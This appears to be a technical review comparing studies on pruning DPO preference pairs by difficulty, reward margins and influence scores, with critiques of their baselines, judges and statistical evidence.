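If wrong labels and near ties do harm, deleting the hardest pairs should improve a model. Several experiments support this, but others find that the hardest pairs are worth keeping. In both sets of experiments, training on a small part of a dataset can match or beat training on all of it. Developers need to know why the results differ, because choosing the wrong pruning method could remove the most useful pairs.

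### Keeping the easy pairs

Gao and colleagues trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They ranked the pairs in two datasets by validation loss and compared three kinds of run: all the pairs in random order, all the pairs from easy to hard, and only the easiest pairs in random order. The third kind used the easiest half of UltraFeedback Binarized and the easiest 60% of Argilla's smaller mix. They used the reward model ArmoRM to evaluate the models' answers at checkpoints during each run.

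Training on the hard pairs lowered the win rate on UltraFeedback by 9.4% overall. The easy pairs worked about as well when shuffled as when sorted, so the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs, not from the order of the easy ones.

Gao and colleagues built a method called Selective DPO on this result. It trains on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, in order from easy to hard. The table compares it with DPO trained on all the pairs.

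| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 12.5% | 15.1% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B, Selective DPO | 28.9% | 27.1% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 15.5% | 18.2% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, Selective DPO | 25.3% | 24.9% | 24.1% |

The 9 to 16% improvement in the paper's summary refers to raw win rates. The length-controlled gains are 12.0 and 6.7 points.

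Even these gains may be somewhat overstated. Gao and colleagues took the DPO scores from an earlier paper but tuned the learning rate for Selective DPO themselves. They also chose to keep half the data based on their earlier experiment, which used the same 805 AlpacaEval 2 prompts. WPO, which reweights pairs instead of deleting them, reached length-controlled win rates of 24.4% and 23.1%, so most of the improvement is possible without deleting pairs.

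In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues tried to separate difficulty from other factors. They treated a reward model's scores as correct, calling it an oracle, and measured each pair's difficulty by the gap between the scores of its two responses. They tested reward model training, DPO, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. Easier pairs consistently gave better results than harder ones, especially for smaller models. Training on only the easiest 20% of pairs often matched or beat training on the full dataset.

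### Keeping the hard pairs

Qi and colleagues kept the 10% of pairs in each dataset with the smallest implicit reward margins. They computed the margins with a published Llama 3 model trained by repeated rounds of DPO, then trained a different model, the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 SFT model, on the selected pairs. GPT-4o judged the trained model's answers on AlpacaEval 2. The table gives length-controlled win rates for four datasets. SHP contains human preferences, and the other three have synthetic labels.

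| Training pairs | SHP | Skywork | UltraFeedback | RLHFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest 10% | 17.9% | 20.6% | 18.4% | 19.9% |
| Random 10% | 16.6% | 19.6% | 17.5% | 18.6% |
| Full dataset | 17.8% | 18.1% | 18.4% | 18.7% |

The hard pairs beat the random ones on every dataset, but only by about one point. A win rate near 19% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.4 points from the choice of prompts alone. No single comparison in the table is convincing, though four small differences in the same direction are weak evidence of a real effect.

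Qi and colleagues also trained reward models with 2 billion parameters and tested them on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score. Training on the hardest 10% of pairs worked better than training on a random 10% for all four datasets. But for three of the four, training on the full dataset gave a higher total score than training on the hard pairs. The largest loss was in reasoning, where accuracy was 83.5% with the full Skywork dataset and 61.4% with its hardest 10%.

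Training on the hardest 5% of SHP gave a total accuracy of 62.8%, while the hardest 10% gave 70.6% and larger shares gave 70 to 71%. The pairs with the most negative margins may be bad training data, while those just above them may be useful. A shortage of data is unlikely to explain the poor result at 5%, since that share still contains about 19,000 pairs, and fewer than 8,000 pairs from Skywork gave 75.9%.

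Qi and colleagues included a baseline they call SDPO and attribute to Gao and colleagues. It did no better than random selection in length-controlled win rate on any of the four datasets. This isn't a fair test of Selective DPO, because the baseline kept 10% of the pairs instead of 50%, and Gao and colleagues had found that keeping too few pairs hurts. Qi and colleagues also mention the uncertainty of a reward model in their description of the baseline, but Selective DPO doesn't use that.

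### Testing easy, middle and negative pairs

Deng and colleagues directly compared pairs from different parts of the difficulty scale. After removing extreme outliers, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 pairs at a time, taken from those with the most positive, near-zero or most negative margins. They did this for both external and implicit margins on TL;DR, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and UltraFeedback. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with reference answers.

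| Pairs used for training | TL;DR | Anthropic | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| External margin, most positive | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| External margin, near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| External margin, most negative | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| Implicit margin, most positive | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Implicit margin, near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
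| Implicit margin, most negative | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| Both margins combined | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| Full dataset | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Pairs with near-zero margins did worse than random pairs in all six comparisons, and pairs with negative margins did much worse. Pairs with positive margins usually did best, but neither margin was reliable alone. Selecting the pairs with the most positive implicit margins worked poorly on TL;DR, and selecting those with the most positive external margins did slightly worse than random selection on Anthropic's data. Combining the two margins, so that a pair scores low if either one suggests the label is wrong, avoided both failures.

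These subsets show what the model learns from one kind of pair alone, but not what would happen if the negative pairs were missing from an otherwise complete dataset. Gao and colleagues come closer to testing that, because they remove the hard pairs and keep the rest.

The choice between easy and hard pairs changes when developers generate new responses instead of filtering existing pairs. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) had models write many responses to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and tested which two to pair. They found that the usual practice of choosing the response with the highest reward and rejecting the one with the lowest gave worse results as the number of responses grew.

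Researchers marked seven positions on the distribution of rewards, including the minimum, the mean (μ), and points one and two standard deviations (σ) from the mean, and tested all 21 possible pairings on four models. Rejected responses worked best at μ − 2σ rather than at the minimum. Pairs with a small reward gap did poorly.

The best pairs still have a very large reward gap, although this result is sometimes taken as support for pairs of moderate difficulty. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the highest of 100 responses is on average about 2.5σ above the mean, which puts it 4.5σ above the recommended rejected response at μ − 2σ. With only five responses, the highest and lowest are on average about 2.3σ apart. A developer with five responses per prompt would therefore seldom have one as low as μ − 2σ, and could reject the worst. The warning against rejecting the minimum applies to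 developers who sample many more. Rejecting the minimum may work poorly for them because the worst of several hundred responses fails in a bizarre way that the model would rarely repeat, so learning to avoid it teaches little.

### Different meanings of "hard"

Some of the disagreement comes from the scores. External and implicit margins are only weakly correlated, so a pair can be easy by one and hard by the other. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) proposes a score that makes use of this difference:

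alignment potential = |external margin| − |implicit margin|

Suppose that, after rescaling, a pair has an external margin of 3 and an implicit margin of 0.5. Its score is 2.5, because the reward model clearly separates the two responses and the language model hasn't learned to. If both margins are 3, the score is zero because the language model has already learned most of the difference. If both are 0.5, the score is also zero, because the reward model finds little difference between the responses. The method therefore favors pairs that are easy for the reward model but hard for the language model. However, because the score uses absolute values, a pair that the language model ranks firmly the wrong way gets the same score as one it has already learned.

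Differences in definition can't explain the sharpest conflict. Qi and colleagues and Deng and colleagues both ranked UltraFeedback by the signed implicit margin and trained on the pairs at the bottom. Qi and colleagues found these pairs slightly better than random ones, while Deng and colleagues found them disastrous. Gao and colleagues ranked pairs by validation loss, which also orders them by the implicit margin, so they deleted much the same kind of pair that Qi and colleagues kept.

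The scoring models may explain part of this. Deng and colleagues trained theirs on 2,000 pairs from the same dataset, so a strongly negative margin marks a pair that contradicts the others. Qi and colleagues used a model trained elsewhere, so a negative margin may mean only that the dataset's standard differs from that model's, and the selected pairs could still agree with each other. Qi and colleagues also tried two other scoring models, which changed the reward model's accuracy by only about one point. But all three were published models, so the test doesn't show the effect of scoring with a model trained on the dataset itself. Training the same language model on both teams' selections would settle the question.

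The studies also kept different shares of the pairs, with Deng and colleagues training on about 3% of UltraFeedback and Qi and colleagues on 10%. If the worst pairs are concentrated at the very bottom, as the SHP result suggests, the larger selection would dilute them.

### Wrong labels and model size

Wrong labels would make hard pairs harmful, since a pair with reversed labels tends to have a negative margin. The results for negative external margins fit this explanation well. On UltraFeedback, a model trained only on the pairs where the reward model scored the rejected response furthest above the chosen one won 26% of its comparisons, while a model trained on random pairs won 83%. Gao and colleagues also saw a larger drop from hard pairs in UltraFeedback than in Argilla's mix, which probably has fewer label errors.

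However, easy pairs can be better even when the labels are right. Wibisono and colleagues provide the best evidence, because in their setup the oracle's scores define which response is better. If the oracle also assigned the labels, none of the hard pairs was mislabeled. Easy pairs were still better when the researchers added noise to the reward estimates, so their advantage doesn't depend on measuring difficulty perfectly. These results fit the finding that reversing the labels of the hardest Argilla pairs didn't help.

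Gao and colleagues argue instead that hard pairs exceed what a small model can learn. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on Argilla's mix from easy to hard, with ten runs for each size. They fitted a curve to ArmoRM's win rates and found its peak:

| Model size | Share of pairs at the peak |
|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 64% |
| 7 billion | 71% |
| 14 billion | 81% |

The trend is plausible, but a model that has seen a larger share of the data has also trained longer. If the win rates came from checkpoints along each run, as in the main experiment, a later peak could mean that larger models tolerate more training of any kind. Running the same test with the pairs in random order would separate the two explanations. Gao and colleagues did rule out some other explanations in a test with Mistral 7B. The decline still occurred when they mixed random pairs into every batch, so that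 the model never stopped seeing easy ones, and when they changed the learning rate.

Two other studies found a similar effect of model size. Wibisono and colleagues report that the advantage of easy pairs is greatest for smaller models. Deng and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on the 10% of UltraFeedback with the highest combined scores. Compared with training on the full dataset, this raised the length-controlled win rate of the 7B model by 6.5 points and that of the 14B model by only 0.2. The raw win rates rose by 5.5 and 2.9 points.

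A model's size may therefore determine how many hard pairs it can use, but size can't explain why the studies disagree. The language model that did better with hard pairs had 8 billion parameters, about the same as the models that did better without them, and the reward models that gained from hard pairs were smaller still. None of the studies used a model larger than 14 billion parameters, so the trend may not continue to the sizes that leading developers train.

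### The quality of the chosen response

When two responses have a large rating gap, the better one is often very good. On UltraFeedback's scale from 1 to 5, a gap of 3 requires a chosen response rated at least 4, while a gap of 0.5 can come from ratings of 1.5 and 1. Selecting pairs with large gaps therefore also selects better chosen responses, so either the gap or the quality of the chosen response could be responsible for the result.

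Pan and colleagues separated the two. They trained the Tulu 3 SFT model on six versions of UltraFeedback and used a large reward model to control the scores of both responses in each pair. In two cases, they kept the chosen responses and replaced only the rejected ones. The win rates are averages over three seeds.

| Average score of chosen responses | Average gap | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
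|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

The win rate depends mainly on the quality of the chosen responses and very little on the gap between chosen and rejected responses. With identical chosen responses, widening the gap from 1.92 to 3.54 raised the win rate by 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 raised it by 0.8. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap about the same raised it by 7 to 9 points.

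In another test, Pan and colleagues sorted five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt by quality. With the worst response always rejected, replacing a low-quality chosen response with the best one raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. With the best response always chosen, changing the rejected response from the second-best to the worst raised the win rate only from 33.6% to 36.5%.

This result weakens the evidence from every experiment that selects pairs by an external score gap. Pang and colleagues found that small-gap pairs gave the lowest win rates, but the cause could have been that the chosen responses in those pairs were worse. The same problem applies to the external margins Deng and colleagues used. Wibisono and colleagues used an oracle, which removes label errors, but selecting pairs with a large oracle gap can still favor those with good chosen responses.

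The quality of the chosen responses doesn't explain Selective DPO's results nearly as well. Gao and colleagues used GPT-4 and ArmoRM to rate the chosen responses in easy, medium and difficult pairs, and found no significant differences. The easy half of their data was apparently better for some other reason, such as having more consistent preferences.

### Who wrote the responses

In the original UltraFeedback, other models wrote the responses. Developers can instead train a model on pairs of its own responses, known as on-policy data. DPO then uses text that the model is likely to produce, which may change how much selection matters.

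Deng and colleagues tested this with two versions of UltraFeedback. One had the original responses. For the other, Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote five responses to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and worst. They used 6,000 pairs from each version to train the Instruct model and a base model that had been through supervised fine-tuning only. The low-gap rows cover pairs that are "hard" in another sense, because their two responses follow about equally closely from the prompt.

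| Model and pairs | Original responses | Responses by Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Base, random | 12.3% | 11.6% |
| Base, low gap | 13.9% | 11.1% |
| Base, combined margins | 19.5% | 21.7% |
| Instruct, random | 22.7% | 31.5% |
| Instruct, low gap | 28.2% | 35.0% |
| Instruct, combined margins | 30.0% | 36.4% |

With random pairs, the Instruct model gained almost nine points from training on its own responses, more than from any selection method. Large combined margins worked best for both models and both versions, so the advantage of easy pairs isn't limited to responses from other models. But low-gap pairs also beat random ones by 3 to 5 points for the Instruct model, while they barely helped the base model. A model that has already been through preference training may learn better from subtle contrasts.

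The two versions of the dataset also have different labels, since GPT-4 rated the original responses and a reward model rated the new ones, so the whole improvement can't be credited to who wrote the text. Pan and colleagues changed fewer things at once, replacing 10% of their data with pairs that included the model's own responses. This raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the other chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Neither experiment explains the conflict over hard pairs, because both Qi and colleagues and Gao and colleagues trained on responses written by other models or people.

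### Fewer training steps

Pruning a dataset also shortens the training run. If training on the full dataset goes on too long, any smaller subset may look like an improvement.

A random subset can beat the full dataset. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, 2,000 random pairs from TL;DR beat all 92,858 by almost ten points. Each run made two passes over its data, so the full run had about 46 times as many updates. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, a random tenth had a higher raw win rate than the full dataset in three of four cases. Their claim that hard pairs usually outperform the full dataset is therefore weak evidence for choosing hard pairs.

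Shorter training isn't always better. Deng and colleagues found that 8-billion-parameter base models trained on 6,000 random UltraFeedback pairs scored five points lower than those trained on the full dataset. Whether or not shorter training helps, the right comparison for a selected subset is a random subset of the same size. Deng and colleagues and Qi and colleagues include one in their main experiments, but not in every test. The two Qwen2.5 models, for example, were trained only on the selected subset and the full dataset, so shorter training may account for part of the gain. The main results for Selective DPO also lack a random subset of the same size. Gao and colleagues partly make up for this with their earlier experiment, which saved checkpoints along each run, so the runs can be compared after equal amounts of training.

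### Longer answers and similar judges

Response length complicates both results. Selective DPO makes models write longer answers, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, and its gains over DPO are roughly 30% smaller in length-controlled win rate than in raw win rate. The hard pairs kept by Qi and colleagues are also longer than average. To test whether length explained their result, Qi and colleagues trained a reward model on the longest tenth of Skywork. It scored 73.0% on RewardBench, compared with 71.9% for a random tenth and 75.9% for the hard pairs, so length could account for about a quarter of the hard pairs' advantage over the random tenth. Length explains part of each result, but not why one favors easy pairs and the other favors hard pairs.

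A selection method can also score well because it picks pairs that match the evaluator's preferences. GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback, and a GPT-4 model judges AlpacaEval 2. The easiest pairs express the most common preferences in the dataset, so training only on them might produce a model whose responses GPT-4 rates especially highly. ArmoRM was the only judge in the early experiments by Gao and colleagues, including the one on model size.

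Tests with fixed answers don't have this problem, and Selective DPO has no clear advantage on them. Gao and colleagues ran six, covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and truthfulness. Compared with ordinary DPO, Selective DPO lowered the average score for three of the four models by 0.8 to 2.1 points and raised it for Qwen by 0.6. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, Mistral 7B dropped from 30.4% to 14.5%. Part of the drop came from correct answers in the wrong format, but Gao and colleagues also attribute it to the removal of difficult pairs, many of which involve mathematics. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%.

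The finding about chosen responses is better supported because it doesn't rest only on GPT-4's preferences. In the test with five ranked responses, better chosen responses also raised the score from 56.1% to 62.2% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

### What the studies measured

The evidence favors removing pairs with strongly negative margins and making sure the chosen responses are good. The evidence is much less clear that moderately hard pairs do harm, particularly in larger models or models that have already had preference training. The table lists the main experiments. Unless otherwise noted, results are win rates on AlpacaEval 2 with a GPT-4 model as judge.

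| Study | Model | Pairs kept or compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | Easiest 50% of UltraFeedback by validation loss | 10 to 16 points above DPO on all pairs, or 7 to 12 with length control |
| Gao and colleagues, size test | Qwen2.5, 3B to 14B | Argilla's mix, from easy to hard; judged by ArmoRM | Best share rises from 64% to 81% |
| Wibisono and colleagues | Several sizes | Easiest 20% by an oracle's score gap; measure not specified | Often matches or beats the full dataset |
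| Qi and colleagues | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Hardest 10% of four datasets by implicit margin | About 1 point above random pairs |
| Deng and colleagues, small subsets | Llama 3.2 3B | 2,000 pairs from three datasets by margin; judged by GPT-4 on each dataset's test prompts | Negative pairs far below random; combined margins best or close to it |
| Deng and colleagues, larger subsets | Llama 3 8B, base and Instruct | 6,000 pairs with the largest combined margins | 5 to 10 points above random pairs with length control |
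| Xiao and colleagues | Four models | 21 pairings of responses by reward | Best rejected response at μ − 2σ |
| Pan and colleagues | Tulu 3 8B SFT | UltraFeedback with controlled quality and gap | Quality of the chosen response matters most |

Most of these results measure how much a judge likes a model's answers to ordinary requests. Training on easy pairs didn't always do better on the few measurements related to honesty and safety. Compared with DPO, Selective DPO lowered TruthfulQA scores by 1 to 2 points for three of four models and raised them by 3 for the other. Qi and colleagues found that, for all four datasets, reward models trained on the hardest tenth were 1 to 4 points more accurate on RewardBench's safety questions than those trained on the full data. This accuracy measures how well a reward model ranks responses, not what a language model does when someone makes a harmful request.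 None of the results in the table measures sycophancy.

The omission matters because a pair can be hard simply for being unusual. Suppose most of a dataset rewards helpful compliance and a few hundred pairs teach the model to refuse a particular kind of dangerous request. The model would learn those pairs late and have a high validation loss on them. Dropping the hardest half of the dataset could remove nearly all of them, yet the win rate on everyday questions would hardly change.

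## How well difficulty scores predict an example's effect

Developers often use a difficulty score as a cheap substitute for measuring a pair's effect. The influence formula shows how this can go wrong. If v is the direction in parameter space that improves a target, a pair's score for that target is

score(d) = β σ(−m) · ⟨v, H⁻¹g⟩

The implicit reward margin m, one measure of difficulty, sets the weight σ(−m) and therefore how strongly the pair changes the model. Whether that change helps or harms depends on the inner product.

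In an example with β = 1 and no curvature, training has so far moved the model one unit along the second of its two parameters. If margins are linear in the parameters, each pair's margin therefore equals the second entry of its gradient difference g. The two targets are helpfulness, which improves in the direction (1, 0), and refusing dangerous requests, which improves in the direction (−1, 1).

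| Pair | g | Margin | Weight | Score for helpfulness | Score for refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, −1) | −1 | 0.73 | 1.46 | −2.19 |
| B | (−2, −1) | −1 | 0.73 | −1.46 | 0.73 |
| C | (2, 3) | 3 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Pairs A and B are equally hard, but A makes the model more helpful and worse at refusing, while B does the opposite. Because both pairs have the same difficulty score, the score can't predict which effect each will have. Difficulty scores could still be useful if hard pairs in real datasets mostly change the model's behavior in the same way.

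### Training on each third of the data

Zhang and colleagues studied this with 5,000 training pairs, 3,000 validation pairs and 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback. They trained two small models, Qwen3-0.6B-Base and Llama-3.2-1B, with five epochs of DPO. After each epoch they computed every training pair's influence on the validation loss and split the pairs into three equal groups. They then continued DPO from that checkpoint on one group at a time.

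Training on the third of pairs with the lowest influence raised the test loss and pushed the average test margin below zero, meaning the model favored the rejected responses on average. The middle third worked best, as the loss fell steadily and the margin grew. The top third lowered the loss at first but then raised it. Overlapping groups, each with 60% of the pairs, produced a similar pattern.

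They therefore propose a truncated influence function, which keeps a pair only if

δ_small < score(d) < δ_large

The two thresholds are percentiles, so the rule discards both ends of the ranking. Zhang and colleagues argue that validation labels are partly subjective, and that a pair with a very high score may just fit the quirks of the validation set. They also show mathematically that random errors in the validation labels weaken the correlation between estimated and true influence. Random errors make the whole ranking less reliable, but they don't justify preferring its middle, because the pairs at the top should still have the highest true influence on average.

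Overtraining seems a better explanation. An influence score predicts the effect of a small training step, not the effect of training on the same pairs many times. The top third did lower the test loss at first, as predicted, and might have done as well as the middle third if training had stopped earlier. The comparison also had no random third, so it's unclear how much better the middle third is than a random sample.

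### Two cheaper scores

Computing influence for the 5,000 pairs took almost ten hours on one GPU for the Llama model, which has only about a billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues looked for scores that need no gradients and chose two.

The first is the loss difference. They train a copy of the model on the validation pairs, then subtract the copy's DPO loss on a training pair from the original model's loss on it. A large difference means that learning the validation pairs also helped with this one. If the copy is a single gradient step of size η away from the original, then to first order

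loss difference ≈ η ∇L_val · ∇L(d)

which is proportional to the influence score without curvature. The second score is the implicit reward margin, which is higher for easier pairs.

Both the loss difference and the implicit margin rose with influence. The loss difference had a correlation of 0.77 with influence on the Qwen model (0.80 by rank), and the implicit margin had a correlation of 0.67 on the Llama model (0.66 by rank). The researchers combined the two scores in a rule called LossDiff-IRM, which keeps a pair only if it falls in the middle range of both. Scoring the 5,000 pairs this way took five minutes, about 1/120 of the time needed to compute influence, though this doesn't include training the copy.

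These correlations are with estimated influence, not with the measured effect of removing pairs. The estimate leaves out curvature. The loss difference is designed to approximate the same estimate, so its high correlation is unsurprising.

A difficulty score can also correlate with an example's estimated influence but be a poor predictor of its real effect. If the margin has a correlation of 0.67 with estimated influence, and estimated influence has a correlation of 0.5 with the measured effect, the correlation between margin and measured effect could be anything from −0.31 to 0.98. The 0.5 is only an illustration, but influence estimates are far from perfect.

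### Why easier pairs had more influence

Easy pairs had more influence even though they have less weight, probably because a pair's margin early in training also contains information about its direction.

Let δ be the change in the model's parameters since DPO began. For small changes, m ≈ β⟨δ, g⟩, so a pair has a positive margin if its gradient difference points the way the model has already moved. Early in training, the model has moved roughly along the average gradient difference of the training pairs. The validation direction v is an average over pairs from the same dataset, so it should be nearly parallel to δ. In that case ⟨v, g⟩ is roughly proportional to m, and without curvature

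score(d) ∝ m σ(−m)

| Margin m | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m σ(−m) | −1.76 | −0.73 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

The score rises steeply while the margin is negative, peaks at a margin of about 1.3, and then falls. Most of the correlation therefore comes from the hardest pairs, which contradict the rest of the data and have large weights. Among pairs the model already ranks correctly, easier ones can have less influence.

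This would also explain why the correlation between margin and influence on the Llama model had fallen to 0.06 by the fifth epoch. By then, the model had probably pushed many pairs past the peak and memorized some wrong labels, so even a mislabeled pair could have a positive margin. The validation direction had also shifted toward the pairs the model still got wrong.

The argument works for validation loss because the training and validation pairs come from the same dataset. A narrower behavior can have its own direction, like refusals in the example above, and the margin may then predict little about a pair's effect. If DPO is strengthening an unwanted behavior, the pairs responsible may even be easy ones, because they point in the direction the model is moving.

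### Comparing the overlap with chance

Zhang and colleagues also tested how many of the pairs kept by each low-compute score would also be kept by influence. They measured this with the overlap coefficient, which is the number of pairs in both selections divided by the size of the smaller selection.

| Score compared with influence | Model | After epoch 1 | After epoch 2 | After epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
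| Loss difference | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Loss difference | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Implicit margin | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Implicit margin | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| LossDiff-IRM | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| LossDiff-IRM | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

Unrelated selections also overlap by chance. If each contains a fraction p of the pairs, they share p² of the dataset, which is a fraction p of either selection. Two random selections of 60% of the pairs would therefore have an overlap of 0.60.

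Zhang and colleagues don't state what share of pairs they kept for this test, but the middle 60%, which they used in the experiment with overlapping groups, fits the table much better than the middle 80% they usually kept by each score in later experiments. Two selections of 80% must share at least three quarters of their pairs, and some overlaps in the table are lower than that. If both scores followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.67 would give an overlap of about 0.70 for the middle 60%, but only about 0.43 for the middle third. The implicit margin's overlap on the Llama model after one epoch was 0.70.

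If the share was 60%, the implicit margin's overlap was 9 or 10 points above chance after one epoch, at most 5 points above after two, and no better than chance after five. LossDiff-IRM's overlap was 10 to 18 points above chance in the first two epochs. It keeps fewer pairs, but chance is still 0.60 because the overlap coefficient divides by the size of the smaller selection. Its highest overlap in those epochs, 0.78, is less than halfway from chance to a perfect match.

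### Training on the selected and dropped pairs

The main experiments train models on the selected pairs, which gives better evidence than a correlation. Zhang and colleagues used five models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, 48,908 UltraFeedback pairs for training and another 12,227 for validation. They trained each model for one epoch, scored the pairs, and trained again for two epochs on the ones they kept. The table shows how often a judge preferred each DPO model's answers to the SFT model's on AlpacaEval, controlling for length.

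| Training pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 78.4% | 63.9% | 73.5% |
| Random, same number as LossDiff-IRM | 75.9% | 64.1% | 76.6% |
| Chosen by a reward model, same number | 83.8% | 69.4% | 80.6% |
| Middle by implicit margin | 77.3% | 63.9% | 83.0% |
| Middle by loss difference | 84.4% | 68.1% | 82.2% |
| LossDiff-IRM | 87.1% | 71.5% | 85.2% |
| Dropped by LossDiff-IRM | 61.2% | 58.3% | – |

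LossDiff-IRM kept 64% of the pairs for the two larger models and 56% for Pythia, and beat every other selection in the table. Dropping the same number of pairs at random had little effect on Qwen and lowered Llama's win rate, so the benefit came from which pairs LossDiff-IRM removed. The average improvement of 13.58% in the paper's summary is a relative change. Averaged over three benchmarks, Llama's win rate rose by 9.4 percentage points.

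Of the two scores, only the implicit margin purely measures difficulty. Keeping only the middle 80% of pairs by margin raised Pythia's win rate by almost ten points, but the larger models' win rates were about the same as with all the pairs. Selecting pairs by loss difference, which compares each pair with a validation set, helped all three models.

For Pythia, the researchers also selected pairs using the influence scores themselves, which gave a win rate of 86.2%, about the same as LossDiff-IRM. Since the two methods probably kept quite different pairs, many selections may work equally well. That would help developers who want a better model, but it would make the results weak evidence about any particular pair.

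The results also show little about whether the scores have the right sign. Reversing the sign of every score would leave the middle 80% unchanged, because the rule discards the same share at both ends. This may be why selection still worked after Zhang and colleagues flipped 40% of the validation labels. With those labels, the win rates were 80.4% for Llama and 68.4% for Qwen, both higher than after training on all the pairs. Zhang and colleagues always varied the two cutoffs together, so the separate effects of removing the lowest and highest scores are unknown. They also chose the cutoffs after comparing results on the benchmarks they report, which may make the gains look somewhat larger than they are.

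Zhang and colleagues call the dropped pairs low-value because training on them alone gave worse results than training on everything. Win rates were almost nine points lower on average across the two larger models, three benchmarks and two training methods. But the dropped set is only about a third of the data, and they did not compare it with a random set of that size. Eleven of the twelve win rates were also above 50%, so the dropped pairs usually still made the model better than it was before preference training.

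### Using one model's scores for another

The margin, the gradient difference and the validation direction, which make up the influence formula, all depend on the model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a pair can benefit one model and harm another. The pairs they selected for different Pythia models overlapped more with each other than with those selected for Llama or Qwen.

These overlaps also need a baseline. Two unrelated selections of 64% would have an overlap of 0.64, and the lowest possible overlap at that size is 0.44. Some of the disagreement between models may also be noise that would appear between two runs of the same model. In an example from the f-INE paper by Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, shuffling the training data changed an influence estimate from 8.65 to 3.42. Comparing selections from several runs of each model would show how much of the disagreement is due to the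 models.

Zhang and colleagues' other results suggest that much of a pair's value is shared between models. The reward model in the table above scored pairs without using the models being trained, yet with DPO, all five models did better on AlpacaEval when trained on the pairs it selected than on the full dataset. The gains were 43% to 72% of those from LossDiff-IRM, which scores the pairs separately for each model.

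Zhang and colleagues cite Qwen3 8B, trained on the pairs with the largest GPT-4 score gaps, as an example of a fixed selection that lowers performance. Its win rate on Vicuna-Bench fell from 62.1% to 52.2%, but that benchmark has only 80 questions, so each win rate has a standard error of more than 5 points. On the two larger benchmarks, the same selection changed the win rate by less than one point.

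Reusing scores is therefore more reasonable for discarding a broad group of bad pairs than for deciding about individual ones. A smaller model from the same family is probably a better source of scores than an unrelated model, but still an imperfect one. *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM FineTuning*, which covers supervised fine-tuning, describes off-the-shelf small models as suboptimal because their learning dynamics are unclear and their influence scores haven't been matched to the larger model's. Difficulty cutoffs may not transfer either, since Gao and colleagues found that larger models could use harder pairs. A cutoff that suits a small model could discard pairs useful to a larger one.

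The most direct test would be to train each model on pairs selected for another model, then compare the result with training on pairs selected for itself and on random pairs. Paulo and colleagues ran a similar test with bad career advice.

### Comparing difficulty with measured effects

No study appears to have removed groups of preference pairs, measured several behaviors, and tested how well the pairs' difficulty predicts the changes. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, come closest, though they add pairs instead of removing them. To stop models from relying on irrelevant features, such as the number of emojis in a response, they add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in those features. Either response in a tie is equally likely to be labeled as better.

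On such a tie, any nonzero margin m is a mistake. Averaged over the two possible labels, the strength of the correction is proportional to tanh(|m|/2), so it grows with the size of the margin. A separate factor determines the direction, and some ties make the reliance worse.

The researchers checked this in a simulation with 20 features by adding one tie at a time and refitting the model. Influence scores predicted whether the tie would help or harm in 99.8% of cases. They also sorted the ties into ten groups by margin size. The average effect in each group followed the curve m tanh(m/2), which is 0.46 at a margin of 1 and 2.72 at a margin of 3. The margin predicted the average effect well, but ties with the same margin could have different effects. The theory behind the curve assumes that irrelevant features vary in the same way in ties as in ordinary pairs.

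Selecting ties with large margins also worked for a language model, Llama-3.2-1B. In one task, the model recommended hotels, and seven irrelevant details usually favored the better hotel in training but the worse one in the test. The model was right 74.6% of the time after training with 500 random ties and 92.1% with the 500 largest-margin ties. In a similar task with emojis, it was right 59.3% of the time with random ties and 68.4% with largest-margin ties. These are clear gains, but the margin suits this problem unusually well because a tie's margin directly measures the mistake the researchers want to remove. The margin of an ordinary pair has no such connection to sycophancy or harmful compliance.

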